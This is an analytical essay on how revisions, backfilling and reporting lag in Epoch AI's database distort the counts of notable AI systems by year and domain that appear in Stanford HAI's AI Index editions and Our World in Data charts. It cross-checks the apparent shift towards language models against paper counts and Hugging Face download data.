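Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) acknowledges that models are missing but suggests that the data can still "reveal trends in relative terms". This holds only if the gaps are similar everywhere. Write $T_L$ and $T_A$ for the true numbers of notable language and audio systems in a year, and $c_L$ and $c_A$ for the fractions of them that Epoch has found. The chart then shows the ratio

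$$\frac{c_L T_L}{c_A T_A} = \frac{c_L}{c_A} \times \frac{T_L}{T_A}.$$

If Epoch finds 80% of the language systems and 40% of the audio systems, the ratio of language to audio systems looks twice as large as it is. If its staff later bring audio up to 80%, the audio count doubles without any change in audio research. Language and vision are the safest domains to compare, since Epoch gives them the same rating in both periods. The 2026 edition of the AI Index warns more bluntly than earlier editions that, because people select the models by hand, the dataset is "not a census of all AI models".

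### The same years in four editions

Each edition of the AI Index uses a newer copy of Epoch's database, so comparing editions shows how much the total for a given year changes. A dash means the edition's published figures don't include a total for that year, or the year was still to come.

| Year of release | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | – | – | 58 | 55 |
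| 2018 | – | – | 51 | 37 |
| 2019 | – | – | 72 | 68 |
| 2020 | – | – | 54 | 50 |
| 2021 | – | – | 75 | 78 |
| 2022 | 38 | – | 86 | 91 |
| 2023 | – | 89 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | – | – | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | – | – | – | 95 |

The total of 89 for 2023 is the sum of the 2024 edition's figures by sector. The totals in the last two columns come from charts of how developers released their models. Stanford HAI warns that these charts may leave out models without a recorded access type, but in each edition a second chart, on access to training code, has the same totals.

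The count for 2022 grew from 38 to 91, a factor of 2.4. Some of that growth could come from looser rules instead of backfilling, since Epoch dropped the state-of-the-art requirement and added the cost criterion between the two counts. The later rise in the citation threshold can't have contributed, because it would lower the count. Of the 53 extra systems, 48 were already counted by 17 March 2025, when the threshold was still 1,000.

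The cost rule probably added few systems. Stanford HAI's 2023 edition estimated training costs for nine large models from 2022, and only five of them (PaLM, BLOOM, Chinchilla, OPT-175B and Minerva) cost more than $1 million. Epoch would probably have counted all five anyway because they were so prominent. The looser state-of-the-art rule is harder to assess, because Epoch hasn't published the reason for each addition.

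Backfilling is still the more likely main cause. The 2023 edition credits its figures to "Epoch, 2022", so Stanford HAI may have copied them before 2022 ended, and Epoch began its collection drive the following autumn.

### Counts that went down

Stanford HAI says the editions differ because Epoch keeps adding new and historic models, but some counts also fell. Between the last two editions, the total for 2018 fell from 51 to 37, and the totals for 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020 each fell by between one and four. Epoch's staff must also have removed some systems, changed their dates or withdrawn their notable status. The net rise of 35 across 2014–2024 combines a gain of at least 61 systems in some years with a loss of at least 26 in others.

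The count for 2018 fell by 14 systems between the two snapshots, while 2017 lost three and 2019 lost four. The higher citation threshold may well have come into use in that period. If so, Epoch did reassess at least some older entries, but the new threshold should have thinned out all three years at a similar rate. Corrected dates don't explain the drop well either, because the systems would have moved to other years, and the adjacent years shrank too. A clean-up that happened to affect 2018, such as merging several versions of the same model, would fit the pattern better, though this is a guess.

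2018 is one of the years in which language may have overtaken vision, so losing more than a quarter of that year's systems in the revision could easily change which domain led. The year of the crossover is therefore less certain than the fact that it happened.

### Did the number of notable systems fall after 2023?

In the snapshot of 12 February 2026, the yearly total drops from 119 in 2023 to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. The previous edition showed a steeper drop of 42%, from 105 in 2023 to 61 in 2024. Stanford HAI said the exact cause was hard to pinpoint, but suggested larger training runs, more complex technology and the difficulty of finding new approaches to modelling. Eleven months later, the 2024 total had risen by 37 systems and the drop was 18%, so much of the decline Stanford HAI was trying to explain came from counting 2024 too early.

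A fairer method is to compare years at the same age, meaning after the same number of editions. In the first edition to include them, 2023 had 89 systems, 2024 had 61 and 2025 had 95. In the second, 2023 had 105 and 2024 had 98. By this measure 2024 was about 7% below 2023, and 2025 started higher than either. If the count for 2025 grows in its first year as the counts for 2023 and 2024 did, it will reach somewhere between

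$$95 \times \frac{105}{89} \approx 112 \quad\text{and}\quad 95 \times \frac{98}{61} \approx 153.$$

This range is very rough because it relies on two earlier years, and the notability rules changed in between. Epoch may also have become quicker at finding models, in which case the 2025 count will grow less. On the other hand, the 2025 systems had only six weeks after the end of the year to enter the database, compared with eleven for the 2024 systems, so more of them may still be missing.

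The 2025 count already shows some sign of growth. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the web page for the same chapter, lists 59 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China, while the chapter itself lists 50 and 30. Stanford HAI doesn't explain the difference or give a new total, but the most natural explanation is that the web page uses a later snapshot. Nine more American models alone would probably raise the 2025 total above the 98 recorded for 2024, although the 2024 figure may have grown too.

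In the metadata it published for the domain chart in January 2026, Our World in Data warns that data for 2026 are incomplete, but that version has no systems from 2026. Its newest year is 2025, which had ended four days before the snapshot, and Our World in Data gives no warning about that year.

### Fewer releases, slow citations or a higher bar?

Reporting lag therefore accounts for much of the apparent fall in the counts. Any remaining fall could reflect fewer notable releases, the time papers take to collect citations, or the rising cost threshold.

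A general slowdown in releases is unlikely. Malik's figures for the whole database rise from 520 models in 2023 to 946 in 2024, while the number of notable models falls. Some of that rise may come from Epoch's special research projects. But uploads to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, also more than tripled between 2023 and 2025.

The first counts by sector show where the loss occurred:

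| Developer | 2023, in the 2024 edition | 2025, in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 51 | 87 |
| Industry and academia together | 21 | 5 |
| Academia | 15 | 1 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

Companies gained 36 notable models, while universities, alone or with companies, lost 30. Slow citations seem to be a good explanation, since academic papers depend on them more than commercial products do. In 2025, when Epoch's data showed no academic models for 2024, Stanford HAI warned that universities might still have produced notable ones, because influential papers can take years to gain recognition.

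This explanation doesn't fit the academic papers of 2023, which had just as little time. Stanford HAI still counted 15 academic models from that year in its next edition. The higher citation threshold can't explain the zero for 2024 either, because that snapshot almost certainly predates it. Something else must have changed. Universities may have set fewer records as training became more expensive, or Epoch's staff may have selected systems differently. The drive that began in autumn 2023 could also have picked up academic systems from that year unusually early.

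The cost threshold probably affects the counts least. Grok 4, the model known to have raised it well above $1 million, came out in 2025, so the higher threshold could have lowered the 2024 count only if Epoch applied it to earlier releases. In 2025 it would have excluded only systems that cost between $1 million and about $5 million and met no other criterion for notability.

Taken together, the evidence points to a small dip in 2024, concentrated in academia, and no established fall in 2025.

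### Checking the shift towards language

Our World in Data describes a "notable shift" towards language systems, which it says have outpaced image recognition, games and biology. Counts of research papers provide a check on this that doesn't depend on Epoch. For the AI Index, Stanford HAI takes English-language papers from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and assigns topics to them automatically. A paper can have several topics.

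| Papers on | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 114,610 | 118,490 | +3% |
| Natural language processing | 41,400 | 52,990 | +28% |
| Generative AI | 13,070 | 34,210 | +162% |

The 2023 figures come from the 2025 edition and the 2024 figures from the 2026 edition. Both editions imply a total of about 243,000 AI papers for 2023, so they seem to use the same collection, although the topic classifier may have changed.

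Language is growing much faster than vision in these data, as we would expect if there were a shift. But there are still more than twice as many papers on vision.

Both measures can be right. A notable system may appear in a single technical report, while a medical imaging group may publish several papers a year without building a system that Epoch would include. Paper counts also miss a growing share of language work because, as Stanford HAI observes, many company laboratories now publish less often or disclose less.

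The percentages in the text of the two editions are unsuitable for repeating this test because the 2025 edition divides by the number of papers and the 2026 edition by the number of topic labels. Dividing by papers in both years puts vision at 47% in 2023 and 46% in 2024, whereas the published percentages show a fall from 47.2% to 22.4%. Confusing a share of systems with a share of entries in the domain chart is the same mistake.

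Downloads from Hugging Face are another measure. Stanford HAI's data cover the 200 most-downloaded models each week, which account for about half of all downloads. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of text generation models rose from 11% to 42%, while the share of models that classify text or convert it into numbers fell from 57% to 3%. Language as a whole therefore fell from 68% to 45%. Image generation rose from 11% to 26%, and multimodal models rose from 1% to 15%.

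These figures support the claims that language leads and that multimodal and image generation systems have risen, but not that language's share grew after 2022. They measure use, not the number of new systems, and exclude models that people can't download, such as those behind ChatGPT.

An outside count can be used to check the growth in the total, but only up to 2023. Ecosystem Graphs, a Stanford project that tracks large general-purpose models, recorded 72 releases in 2022 and 149 in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's 2024 edition. Epoch's collection drive is therefore unlikely to be the only reason its total rose in 2023. The Stanford HAI edition doesn't divide the releases by domain, so they can't be used to check the shift towards language.

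### Why the large-scale count is not independent

Our World in Data's *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* counts models trained with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP, and language dominates it too. This agreement isn't an independent check on the counts by domain, because both charts use Epoch's data and take their domain labels from the same field of its database. If Epoch's staff label a model wrongly, the error can appear in both charts.

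The large-scale and notable counts also share many models. Nearly half of the large-scale models that Epoch AI had identified by May 2025 met its notability criteria, so Epoch includes them in both counts. The compute threshold for large-scale models also favours language, because few vision, speech or biology models use that much compute. Language would lead the large-scale count even if developers were producing equal numbers of important systems in every domain.

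Epoch's search for large-scale models is partly separate from its main search. Staff looked through model repositories, non-English media and leaderboards, with particular attention to Chinese sources, and kept a separate table of models that might exceed the threshold. This can turn up large models that the main search missed, but it doesn't show how many small models are missing, and the specialist domains consist mostly of small models.
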